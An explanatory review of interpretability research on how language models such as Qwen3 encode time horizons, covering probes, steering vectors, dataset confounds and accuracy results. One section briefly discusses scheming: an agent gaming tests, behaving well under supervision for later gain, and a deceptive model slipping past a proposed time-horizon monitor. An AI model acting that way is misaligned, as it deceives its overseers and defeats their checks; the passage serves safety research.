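# How language models represent short-term and long-term time horizons

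## Time horizon, time preference and looking ahead: what is being measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. People ask these models questions in which time matters, such as whether to take a payout today or wait for a larger one, or whether a company should patch a failing machine or redesign it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, want to know whether something inside the model separates short-term from long-term answers, and whether changing it changes the answers.

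Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The model is small enough that they ran most of their experiments on a laptop. Mráz and Shenk (2026) used Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Justin Shenk is an author of both papers, so the studies are not fully independent.

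### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model takes in text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list it computes for one token at one layer is an activation. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. One can picture such an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

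The layers add to the list and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The residual stream is the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as

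h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities.

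*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that each component reads from and writes to. Researchers can copy the vector at any layer and study it, or add their own vector, which the later layers process with the rest. They often do this at the last token of the prompt, because each token draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt.

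### Representing a concept linearly

A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept is hypothesised to vary. In the classic example, from earlier models of single words, the vector from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions. For time horizons, the direction would run from short-term to long-term.

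Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings of "linear" in use. In the first, all pairs of examples that differ only in the concept differ along the same line. In the second, a weighted sum of the activation's values predicts the concept. In the third, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. They proved that a suitable choice of geometry unifies the three, and they tested the idea on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters.

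That proof is of limited use for research on time. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that it covers only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. The studies of time horizon also steer models at middle and later layers, where evidence for one reading of the hypothesis does not automatically count as evidence for another.

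Lee and colleagues also object that people state the hypothesis too loosely. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every feature a model uses is a direction, which is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In its weak form, it is that some features are directions, which no counterexample can refute. They recommend naming the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data each time. Instead of "Language models have a time-horizon direction", one would write "At layer 24 of Qwen3-32B, a linear function separates these short-term answers from these long-term ones", which an experiment could show to be wrong.

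The way researchers label a feature can affect how accurately a classifier detects it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. People also chose the labels "short-term" and "long-term", and the model may divide time horizons differently.

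### Reading, use and steering

Anyone who reports a time direction may be making one of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a linear probe can read the concept. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and, for example, labels a positive total "long-term". The probe is separate from the model. If it works, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, though possibly mixed with something else. Park and colleagues note that if the French passages in a body of text are mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly detect French. Mráz and Shenk take their probes' high accuracy as evidence that the contrast in their training examples is linearly accessible, but they do not claim to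 have isolated time horizon. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storing features linearly and being able to recover them linearly as separate assumptions.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Information can be present in the residual stream without affecting the answer. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and stress that probing alone cannot establish use. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode the direction of a causal relation without expressing it in their yes/no answers. To test for use, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

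The remaining claim is that adding the direction changes behaviour. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h → h + α·d

where d is the direction and α the steering strength, with positive values pushing towards the long term. If a positive α yields more long-term answers and a negative α more short-term ones, the researchers have a working control. They have not thereby shown how the model arrives at its answers when nobody interferes. A strong push can take an activation to a region that no ordinary prompt would reach, and behaviour there is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

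A probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose the first coordinate of every activation were expressed in smaller units, so that its value became ten times larger. The first entry of a steering vector would have to grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the first weight of a probe would have to shrink tenfold to give the same reading. Turning one into the other therefore requires a further assumption about the geometry of the space. Rios-Sialer and colleagues make that assumption when they steer with a vector derived from a probe. Mráz and Shenk don't need it at this step because they steer with the difference between two average activations.

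### Four quantities under one name

So far this report has used "time horizon" to mean whatever the direction is supposed to capture. But the phrase "planning horizon" is used for at least four quantities, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

One kind of time horizon is whether a text or an option is about the near or the distant future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave their model single goals, such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" and "become a top chef in the city", and asked whether each was short-term or long-term. To answer, the model needs to know roughly how long things take, but it doesn't have to choose between options. A probe trained on short-term and long-term answers measures this kind of horizon most directly.

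A prompt can also state a time horizon in the strict sense, meaning a deadline after which the outcomes of a choice no longer count. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' prompts, the model plays the head of a household who must choose between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years, and must pick whichever brings the greatest benefit within 8 months. Only the $20,000 arrives in time, but the model chose the $500,000. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call such a choice incoherent because the chosen option cannot bring any benefit before the deadline. The model may have encoded "8 months" poorly, or encoded it well but not used it, and the answer alone does not show which.

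Time preference is how much less (or more) an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Mráz and Shenk measure it with prompts in which a user asks the model whether to take a sum of money now or a larger sum later. If the prompt gives no deadline, neither answer is a mistake. Economists use the term for people, but for a model, "preference" need only mean a regular pattern in which options it picks.

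Look-ahead is how far into its upcoming output a model's current activations carry information. Suppose a model is writing a three-day travel plan, and a probe can use its activations during the first day's lunch to predict which museum it will name on the third day. The model then has look-ahead over that stretch of text. Look-ahead is measured in tokens, not calendar time, so a model could write a sentence about the year 2500 with almost no look-ahead. Success with such a probe can mislead. In a code-writing test described on the project page *What is temporal awareness?*, a function's name and inputs were as predictive as the model's activations.

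### Discounting, and why ten years can be clear and unattractive

Time preference has a standard mathematical form, which makes its independence from the other quantities easy to see. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe each option by a reward r and a delay t and write its value as

V = λ(t)·r

where λ(t) is the weight that the agent gives to a reward after delay t. The agent picks the option with the highest V. A λ that stays at 1 means that delay makes no difference, and a λ that falls quickly means impatience. For people, researchers typically use a hyperbolic form:

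V = r / (1 + kt)

The number k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite a k of about 0.013 for people in a control group, with delays measured in days.

One offer in Mráz and Shenk's experiment is a choice between $100 now and $1,000 in 3,650 days. With k = 0.013, the denominator is 1 + 0.013 × 3,650 = 48.45, so the $1,000 is worth about $21 today and the agent takes the $100. With k = 0.001, the denominator is 4.65, so the $1,000 is worth about $215 and the agent waits. Both agents put the same delay into the formula, so a probe that recovered "3,650 days" perfectly from their activations would not predict which of them waits. Conversely, a model might choose the $1,000 simply because the number is larger, without processing the delay at all.

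Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.013, the first 30 days of waiting remove about 28% of a reward's value, while 30 more days on top of ten years remove less than 1% of the remaining value. Under exponential discounting, the main alternative, every month removes the same fraction of the remaining value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues fit the hyperbolic form to language models and obtain lower values of k than for people, but they leave open whether this form suits the models.

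The formula also explains the error in the household example. Without a deadline, at k = 0.013, the $500,000 in ten years is worth roughly $10,300 today and the $20,000 in six months roughly $5,900, so even someone with ordinary human impatience could reasonably choose the larger sum. The 8-month deadline in effect sets λ(t) to zero for everything that arrives later, which makes the same choice an error. An experimenter who counted only how often the model picks the later option would record patience in both cases.

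### Why safety researchers care

Rios-Sialer and colleagues motivate their work by noting that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long periods, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. An AI agent that weighs only near outcomes might make a program pass today's test but leave a fault that surfaces next year. Patience is not in itself a defect, but an agent that gives great weight to distant outcomes can make sacrifices now for a later gain, and behaving well under supervision may be one of them. Mráz and Shenk also raise a more everyday concern: models already give advice on choices whose harms or benefits come late, and a bias toward either the short or the long term would affect many users.

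A model's answer may also be a poor guide to the time horizon it is using. *What is temporal awareness?* distinguishes the stated horizon, which the model reports in its answer, from an internal horizon, which researchers would infer from its activations. A model might recommend something modest and short-term while the computation behind the recommendation served a distant goal. The project proposes to monitor for that gap with a probe that takes little compute, on the grounds that a single layer's activations already reveal a model's "temporal scope".

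The proposal conflates quantities that the examples above distinguish. It defines the internal horizon as the point beyond which the model gives the future no weight, which is a matter of time preference. But a probe trained on short-term and long-term text mainly detects what the text is about. A monitor built on such a probe could flag a model that is summarising a report on sea levels in 2100 and miss a patient, deceptive model that is writing about a short-term topic.

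## Writing the short-term and long-term examples

To find a time direction, researchers collect many pairs of answers, one short-term and one long-term, record the model's activations on each, and look for what separates the two groups. Only these examples define "long-term" for the resulting probe or steering vector, so what it captures depends on them.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Take the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on the long-term examples minus the average on the short-term ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that the difference within pair i is a sum of three parts:

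d(i) = t + c + e(i)

Here t comes from the time horizon, c from anything else that regularly accompanies it, such as more formal wording, and e(i) from whatever is peculiar to pair i. Averaging over N pairs leaves t and c unchanged and shrinks the e(i) part roughly in proportion to 1/√N. With 300 pairs, it falls to about a seventeenth of its typical size. Adding more pairs of the same kind therefore won't remove c. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, settled on 250 pairs per vector after checking how quickly the vectors converge, but a vector can converge on a mixture of t and c just as quickly as on t alone. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and these vectors steered about equally well but pointed in different directions.

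### Explicit and implicit pairs

Rios-Sialer and colleagues assembled two sets of 500 pairs. Each pair gives a short-term and a long-term answer to the same question or unfinished sentence. In the explicit set, time words distinguish the two answers. For example, "Innovation should aim for" can end with "products we can ship this quarter" or "technologies that matter in 20 years". The set has 20 pairs on each of 25 topics, from hiring to crisis response. A probe could do well on it by learning only to associate words like "quarter" with short-term answers and "20 years" with long-term ones.

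The implicit set is meant to prevent that. One item begins "Organizational focus should be on" and offers two endings, "firefighting and troubleshooting" and "culture-building and capability development". The set has 50 pairs for each of ten contrasts, such as fix versus build, harvest versus cultivate, and consume versus invest. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 of these pairs to train their probes and build their steering vector, because a vector from the explicit set would partly encode vocabulary. They then tested the probes on the explicit set.

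Mráz and Shenk instead trained on 400 explicit questions, tested on another 100, and used 300 implicit questions only to check whether the result carried over. They kept both answers to each question in the same set, either training or test, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising a question from training. The examples in the two studies may be related, since Mráz and Shenk thank Avigya Paudel, who co-wrote the other paper, for helping to curate theirs.

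### What the controls catch

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first drafts of both 500-pair sets. The same model and Gemini 3 Flash then scored each pair separately, from 1 to 5, on four criteria:

- **Vocabulary:** the two answers use equally complex words, and the implicit ones contain no time words.
- **Surface form:** they match in length and grammar.
- **Tone:** they match in formality, hedging, specificity and sentiment.
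- **Content:** they differ clearly in being immediate or long-term, and in nothing else.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues revised or discarded pairs with an average below 3.5. This rule is lenient. If the average covers all four criteria, a pair that scores 1 for tone and 5 on the rest passes with a 4. One of the two judges also wrote the drafts. The implicit item quoted above got through even though "firefighting and troubleshooting" has 32 characters against 43 for the alternative, and few managers would describe their own priorities as "firefighting".

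Other controls deal with option order and labels, which matter when the prompt contains both options and the model has to pick one. Tan and colleagues, whose work Braun reviews, found that models are biased towards particular answer letters, and that this partly explains why steering is unreliable even with balanced training data. Rios-Sialer and colleagues randomised which option came first. In one of their searches for the components involved in the choice, they also ran every question in both orders and under seven labelling schemes, including (A)/(B), (1)/(2), (One)/(Two) and a pair of symbols. An effect that holds across all of these is unlikely to come from a bias towards the letter A. Order doesn't matter for the probes, because each prompt contains the question followed by only one of the answers.

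None of this establishes that the labels are right. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that no human validated them.

### What else separates the two sides

The larger problem is c, the differences that regularly accompany the time horizon. Mráz and Shenk write that long-term answers tend to be more abstract, strategic, systemic and preventive, while short-term answers tend to be more urgent, local, reactive and operational. If these features dominate, they write, steering changes a broad style of answer rather than the time horizon alone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own vector.

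The confounds in the implicit set result largely from its design. Because the set excludes time words, its examples have to express the contrast in other ways. Its ten contrasts include tactical versus strategic, react versus anticipate, and execute versus design, which are nearly the same as the confounds themselves. Some of the others are only loosely related to time. "Preserve versus transform" treats preservation as short-term, though a seed bank preserves seeds for centuries and a shop can transform its prices overnight. The implicit set therefore makes it less plausible that a probe succeeds by detecting time words, but more plausible that it succeeds by detecting one of these other contrasts.

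If a probe trained on one set works on the other, it does not depend entirely on time words. But it may still depend on abstraction, because the explicit pairs differ in many of the same ways as the other pairs. For example, "products we can ship" is more concrete than "technologies that matter", regardless of the dates attached to them.

These features are hard to separate because they usually occur together. Emergencies are urgent and call for a reaction, and plans for distant years tend to lack detail. Researchers could write pairs based on exceptions to this pattern. Planting an oak for its shade is concrete and local, but its benefit comes many years later. Rethinking the purpose of a meeting five minutes before it starts is abstract but immediate. A direction for time horizon should place the oak on the long-term side and the meeting on the short-term side, and a direction for abstraction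 should reverse them.

### One implicit pair, taken apart

An implicit item from Mráz and Shenk begins "When the system fails, the first priority becomes". Its two endings differ in at least ten ways.

| | "containing the spreading damage before it escalates" | "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence" |
|---|---|---|
| When the benefit comes | During the present failure | When the next failure would have happened |
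| Urgency | The damage is spreading | No time pressure |
| Stance | Reacts to a failure | Prevents a failure |
| Scope | The affected part | The whole system |
| Abstraction | An event in progress | A design |
| Kind of work | Operations | Engineering |
| Tone | Alarming | Calm |
| Time language | "before" | "recurrence", which implies a later event |
| Grammar | Ends with a clause, on a verb | Ends with a phrase of purpose, on a noun |
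| Fit with the question | An obvious first priority | An odd first priority |

Only the first row is about the time horizon. The lengths are well matched, at 51 and 50 characters. A ban on time words can remove dates and durations but still leave temporal language, such as "before" here. The last row could also matter, because a competent team would contain the damage first, which makes the short-term answer the more sensible one.

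Researchers could remove the urgency by changing the short-term ending to "containing the damage to minimize disruption" and leaving the long-term ending alone. The damage would then no longer spread or escalate. This edit also makes the endings more alike grammatically and drops "before", but the short-term ending is still reactive, local and operational. Researchers could make the same kind of edit throughout the set and recompute the direction. If the direction stayed almost the same, urgency had contributed little to it. A large change would mean that urgency, or something else the edits removed, had been a large part of what they were calling time.

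Removing the difference between reacting and preventing is harder. Suppose the short-term ending becomes "disabling the faulty module to prevent recurrence". Both endings now describe prevention and finish with the same three words, but the new one is no longer clearly short-term. Disabling a module is quick, but its benefit comes at the next failure, just as the redesign's does. The original label relied on the reactive wording, and the pair leaves unclear whether "short-term" refers to how long an action takes or to when its benefits arrive.

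### Investment prompts and single goals

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also built two sets that keep more of the text constant. One consists of 4,588 investment prompts, including the household choice with the 8-month deadline. All follow a template with labelled sections, including the situation, task, objective and constraint. The amounts of money and the delays vary, and the constraint is absent or one of 16 horizons, from one second to five centuries.

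Two such prompts can be identical except that one has "1 year" where the other has "5 centuries", so neither describes a more strategic or preventive option. The A/B pairs can only divide activations into two groups, but with these prompts researchers can check whether the groups fall in order, with a month between a day and a year. Because reward, delay and deadline vary separately, researchers can also distinguish a response to the deadline from a response to the larger sum. The fixed sections let them match each part of one prompt to the same part of another, as activation patching requires (replacing one component's activation with its value from another prompt).

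The drawbacks are that the prompts contain time words again, every choice is about money, and the prompt looks more like a form than like something a user would type. In the sample configuration, the delay ranges from 1 day to 20 years for the "short-term" option and from 1 year to 100 years for the "long-term" option, with no requirement that the short-term delay be shorter. In a small fraction of prompts, the "short-term" option may therefore pay out later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no systematic effect of this on their results.

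The other set consists of paired goals, such as cooking a family dinner and becoming a top chef, which the model labels one at a time as short-term or long-term. A model that picks the long-term answer in an A/B choice may have recognised it as long-term or may just have preferred it. The labelling task involves no reward to weigh, so a correct label suggests that the model recognised the time horizon.

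Both goals in a pair come from the same area of life, every prompt has 34 tokens, and no goal contains a time word. Half the pairs use the wording "short-term or long-term" and the other half use "long-term or short-term". Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the pairs in batches of 20, and the researchers checked each batch by hand before asking for the next.

They ended up with 200 pairs and kept only the 160 that the model classified correctly. They judged that 25 of the 40 failures involved goals with an ambiguous horizon, and that the other 15 were the model's mistakes, such as calling "catalog moon lore from old hill folk" a short-term goal. So one pair in eight had a debatable label, even after a human check and a design rule that the horizon be unambiguous. The remaining 160 presumably still include debatable pairs that the model happened to answer as intended. The two sets of 500, whose labels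 no human validated, probably contain some as well.

Keeping only the successes also limits experiments on the 160 pairs to goals the model already handles correctly, so they cannot explain why it fails on others. The set also has a confound, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues call achievement vocabulary. Its long-term goals are about mastering a skill, growing something small into something large, or accumulating a lot of something. In 74 of the 160 pairs, the cue is a career or mastery. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting ambition instead of time horizon.

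### The myopic-reward questions

An older set of questions, "myopic-reward", is closer to what economists mean by time preference. Perez and colleagues published it in 2022 in a collection of test questions written by language models. Each of its 1,000 items offers a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Braun quotes an item that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

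Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with a short-sighted option and a patient one when they introduced contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They give the model each question twice, with both options visible, and append the letter of the short-sighted option to one copy and the letter of the patient option to the other. The two texts differ by a single token, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the shared text contributed. If the short-sighted option is (A) about as often as (B), the effects of the letters themselves also average out, and the remaining difference should come from what the letters stand for. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) still includes this question set among its tests, after removing duplicates and overlaps with the test questions.

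This format deals with most of the differences in the table above, but the two answers still differ in the amount of money as well as the time. Under hyperbolic discounting, taking the 10 dollars makes sense only if k is above (100/10 − 1)/7, or about 1.29 per day, roughly a hundred times the human figure of 0.013. Giving up 90 dollars to avoid a week's wait is a bad deal by almost any standard, so a vector built from such questions might separate foolish answers from sensible ones, or small sums from large. The patient answer also requires waiting only a week, which is shorter than the "short-term" 30-day plans in some of the explicit pairs.

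## Finding the direction and testing how well it classifies

Once researchers have the pairs, finding a direction takes little code. They run the model on each answer, save its activations, and fit a boundary between the short-term and long-term answers. Several choices in this process affect both what the direction captures and how accurate it looks.

### From answers to activations

Mráz and Shenk give Qwen3-32B a question followed by one of two prepared answers, and the model processes the answer token by token as if it had written it, a method called teacher forcing. The 400 training questions yield 800 such texts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead put both the question and the answer in the user's message. In both cases the model writes nothing at this stage, and the labels describe text that the researchers supplied, so even a perfect probe would not show which answer the model would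 choose.

The researchers then record the residual stream. Mráz and Shenk record it at seven of the model's 64 layers, every fourth layer from 24 to 48. Rios-Sialer and colleagues record it at all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, where each activation has 2,560 numbers.

The probe needs one vector per answer, but an answer has several tokens, each with its own activation. Mráz and Shenk average the activations over all the answer's tokens. They expected this to suit steering better than using a single token, because they steer throughout the generated text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead use only the last token's activation, since it can include information from all the tokens before it.

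The results depend a good deal on which token counts as the last. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first used the final token of the whole prompt, which in Qwen's chat format is a line break just before the model's reply. Every prompt ends with this same token, so any information there about the answer must have arrived through attention. Their best probe at this position was about 93% accurate. When they moved to the last token of the answer itself, the best accuracy rose to 99.2%, and the length of the difference-in-means vector grew from 2.62 to 30.30. They dismiss the earlier vector as essentially noise, which is hard to reconcile with the probe's 93% accuracy at the same position.

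A drawback of the new position is that its activation also encodes the answer's last word. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had this problem in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studied how LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. They normally read the activation at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so that statements about China formed one cluster whether they were true or false. Some of the gain from 93% to 99.2% may likewise come from the answers' last words.

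Finally, Rios-Sialer and colleagues hold out 60 of their 300 implicit pairs for testing and train on the other 240. Like Mráz and Shenk, they keep both answers to a question in the same set. Accuracy on the training answers would be meaningless because, with 480 answers and 2,560 numbers for each, a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels.

### Three ways to fit a direction

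The simplest method is the difference in means:

d = μ(long) − μ(short)

where μ(long) and μ(short) are the average activations of the two groups. To classify a new activation x, one computes d·(x − m), where m is the point halfway between the averages, and labels a positive result "long-term". This method has nothing to tune. The vector is also the actual displacement from one group to the other, so researchers can add it straight back into the residual stream, and Mráz and Shenk chose it for steering on those grounds. Its weakness as a classifier is that it ignores how widely the answers scatter around each average.

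Logistic regression models the probability of the long-term label directly:

P(long | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Logistic regression finds the weights w and the offset b that make the correct labels most probable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also penalise large weights, ten times more heavily than the scikit-learn library does by default. Before fitting, they rescale each of the 2,560 numbers to the same spread, because the penalty would otherwise favour numbers that vary a lot. Logistic regression is often the more accurate classifier because it optimises only for the labels.

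The third method corrects the difference in means for scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(long) − μ(short))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within the groups and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse is called whitening. It reduces the weight on directions in which answers differ for unrelated reasons. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression would find this same direction if it had unlimited data and both groups had the same covariance. With only 800 answers the estimate of Σ is poor, and inverting it directly would magnify the errors. Mráz and Shenk therefore use

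Σ(reg) = Σ + 0.01·σ̄²·I

where σ̄² is the average variance of a coordinate and I is the identity matrix. This adds 1% of the average variance to every coordinate.

Marks and Tegmark argue that the most accurate of these directions may not be the best estimate of the concept. For example, the directions for truth and topic might lie at an oblique angle to each other. If topics are equally common among true and false statements, the difference in means cancels out topic and recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from topic and so classifies statements more accurately.

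They tested this by adding each direction to the model's activations and measuring how far this moved the model's judgement of false statements towards "true", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full conversion. They fitted the directions on statements about cities and tested them on Spanish translations. The difference in means did better in the model with 13 billion parameters, scoring 0.77 to logistic regression's 0.13. Its advantage is doubtful in the 70-billion model, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55 and logistic regression was better at moving judgements of true statements towards "false".

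Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their steering vector in two ways. The main text derives it from the logistic probe, while the appendix on steering defines it as a difference in means over all 300 pairs. These two methods generally give different directions.

### How a confound tilts the direction

The argument for using the difference in means depends on the other feature being balanced across the two groups. In the time-horizon pairs it isn't balanced, because long-term answers are also more abstract. A two-dimensional example shows the consequence.

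In this example, the first coordinate is time horizon and the second is abstraction. Short-term answers average (−1, −0.5) and long-term answers average (1, 0.5), so the difference in means is d = (2, 1), which points 27 degrees away from the horizon axis. An answer with horizon h and abstraction a gets the score 2h + a, and is classified as long-term if the score is positive.

This works well for typical answers. But the oak, at say (1, −3), scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the probe wrongly labels it short-term. The last-minute rethink of a meeting's purpose, at say (−1, 3), scores −2 + 3 = +1, so the probe wrongly labels it long-term.

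Whitening can reduce the tilt or make it worse, depending on how much abstraction varies within each group. Suppose the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and horizon has a standard deviation of 1. If abstraction has a standard deviation of 2, the whitened direction is (2, 0.25), which is close to pure horizon. If abstraction has a standard deviation of 0.5, the whitened direction is (2, 4), which mostly measures abstraction.

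| Direction | Abstraction varies widely (SD 2) | Abstraction varies little (SD 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon axis alone | 0° tilt, 84% correct | 0° tilt, 84% correct |
| Difference in means | 27° tilt, 81% correct | 27° tilt, 89% correct |
| Whitened | 7° tilt, 85% correct | 63° tilt, 92% correct |

In the right-hand column, the directions more closely related to abstraction are more accurate, so a researcher who chose the most accurate direction would get the one that least resembles time horizon. Logistic regression does not avoid this problem, because under these assumptions it converges on the whitened direction.

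Adding training pairs in which the confound runs the other way does help. If half the pairs were like the oak, with the long-term answer less abstract by 1, the average difference in abstraction would be zero and d would be (2, 0). If a quarter of them were, the tilt would fall to 14 degrees. Marks and Tegmark similarly combined statements of the form "x is larger than y" with ones of the form "x is smaller than y". Their probes became more accurate on unrelated datasets, although in the 13-billion-parameter model the new difference-in-means direction had less effect on the model's judgements (0.26, down from 0.71). Neither study of time horizon used such counterexamples in training.

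### Accuracy in Qwen3-32B

Mráz and Shenk trained four kinds of probe on explicit answers and tested each on the 100 held-out explicit questions and the 300 implicit ones.

| Probe, trained on explicit answers | Explicit test questions | Implicit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.0% (layer 28) | 83.5% (layer 24) |
| Whitened logistic regression | 99.0% (layer 32) | 80.3% (layer 28) |
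| Difference in means | 96.0% (layer 24) | 77.0% (layer 32) |
| Whitened difference in means | 99.0% (layer 32) | 80.3% (layer 28) |

Each question contributes two answers, so there are 200 answers in the explicit test and 600 in the implicit one. On the explicit test, the difference in means made 8 errors and each of the other methods made 2. On the implicit test, the methods made between 99 and 138 errors. The two whitened probes made the same number of errors on each test, roughly as expected from the proof about logistic regression.

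These figures are slightly inflated, because each comes from the best of seven layers, chosen by its score on the same test questions. The best layer also differs between the two columns, so someone who chose layer 24 for the difference in means because of its explicit score might not get 77% on implicit answers.

Accuracy falls by 16 to 19 percentage points when the answers contain no time words. The probes evidently relied on those words to some extent, but they still classify four in five answers correctly, so they must also use other information. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because a probe has a cut-off as well as a direction. If implicit answers as a group lie further towards the long-term side, the old cut-off will mislabel many short-term ones, even if every long-term answer still scores higher than the short-term answer to the same question. Comparing the scores of the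 two answers to each question would avoid this problem.

### Accuracy in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer on implicit pairs. Accuracy on the held-out implicit pairs was about 80% at layer 0, passed 95% around layer 17, and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26.

The probe's 99.2% accuracy corresponds to one error on the 120 test answers. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99.9%. A layer that scores 95% makes six errors, only five more than the best layer. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the best layer is precisely layer 26, which matters for the later comparison with the layers where steering works best.

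To check that such high accuracy wasn't an artefact of fitting so many weights, they randomly shuffled the "short-term" and "long-term" labels on the training answers and fitted a new probe, ten times per layer. Accuracy stayed at about 50% at every layer. The high accuracy therefore comes from a real difference between the two groups, not from a fault in the procedure.

The shuffled-label control cannot show that the signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept", as Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the answers, including abstraction, tone and vocabulary as well as time horizon. A classifier that only looked for the word "capability" would also drop to 50%.

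The cross-dataset test is more informative. The layer-26 probe scored above 95% on the explicit set without retraining. This result cannot be due to time words, though it may be due to a style that the two sets share.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to find the contrast without labels, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The explicit short-term and long-term answers separated visibly, even at layer 0, which they attribute to vocabulary. The implicit answers did not separate, and the largest component accounted for only 2 to 5% of the variance, so the short-term/long-term contrast is a small part of how those answers differ. They think this suggests that the concept is real but subtle, though a small, consistent difference in wording would produce the same result.

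### What 80% at layer 0 suggests

The probe already labels about 96 of the 120 answers correctly at layer 0, the start of the network. The activation there encodes mainly the answer's last token, with at most one round of attention to the words before it. That leaves almost no computation for working out that redesigning an architecture brings results later than containing a failure.

The likely explanation is that the answers' last words differ between the groups. An answer that ends in "development" is more likely to be long-term than one that ends in "troubleshooting", and a probe can learn many such associations from 480 answers. The implicit set contains no time words, but it evidently contains other words that predict the label.

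Some of the remaining 19 points may come from the probe having more words to go on, so it would be wrong to credit them to an understanding of time. As the layers go on, attention brings information about earlier words into the last token's activation. A probe at layer 17 can therefore use the whole answer's vocabulary, while one at layer 0 has access to little more than the answer's end.

The early layers also make the cross-dataset result harder to interpret. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that accuracy on the explicit set closely tracks accuracy on the implicit set across all layers. If that includes layer 0, cues in the last word or two also transfer between the sets, so successful transfer does not by itself show that the probe has found anything deeper than wording.

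### Why 99.2% and 77% do not conflict

The two studies' results on classifying implicit answers are compatible because their probes had different training data. The probe that scored 99.2% was trained on implicit answers, and the one that scored 77% was trained only on explicit answers.

| | Tested on explicit answers | Tested on implicit answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on explicit answers** (Qwen3-32B) | 96–99% | 77–83.5% |
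| **Trained on implicit answers** (Qwen3-4B) | above 95% | 99.2% |

The studies also differ in model, pooling and number of layers, and the 77% was obtained with the difference in means. The closest comparison is between the two logistic regressions. One scored 83.5% on transfer from explicit to implicit, and the other scored more than 95% on transfer from implicit to explicit.

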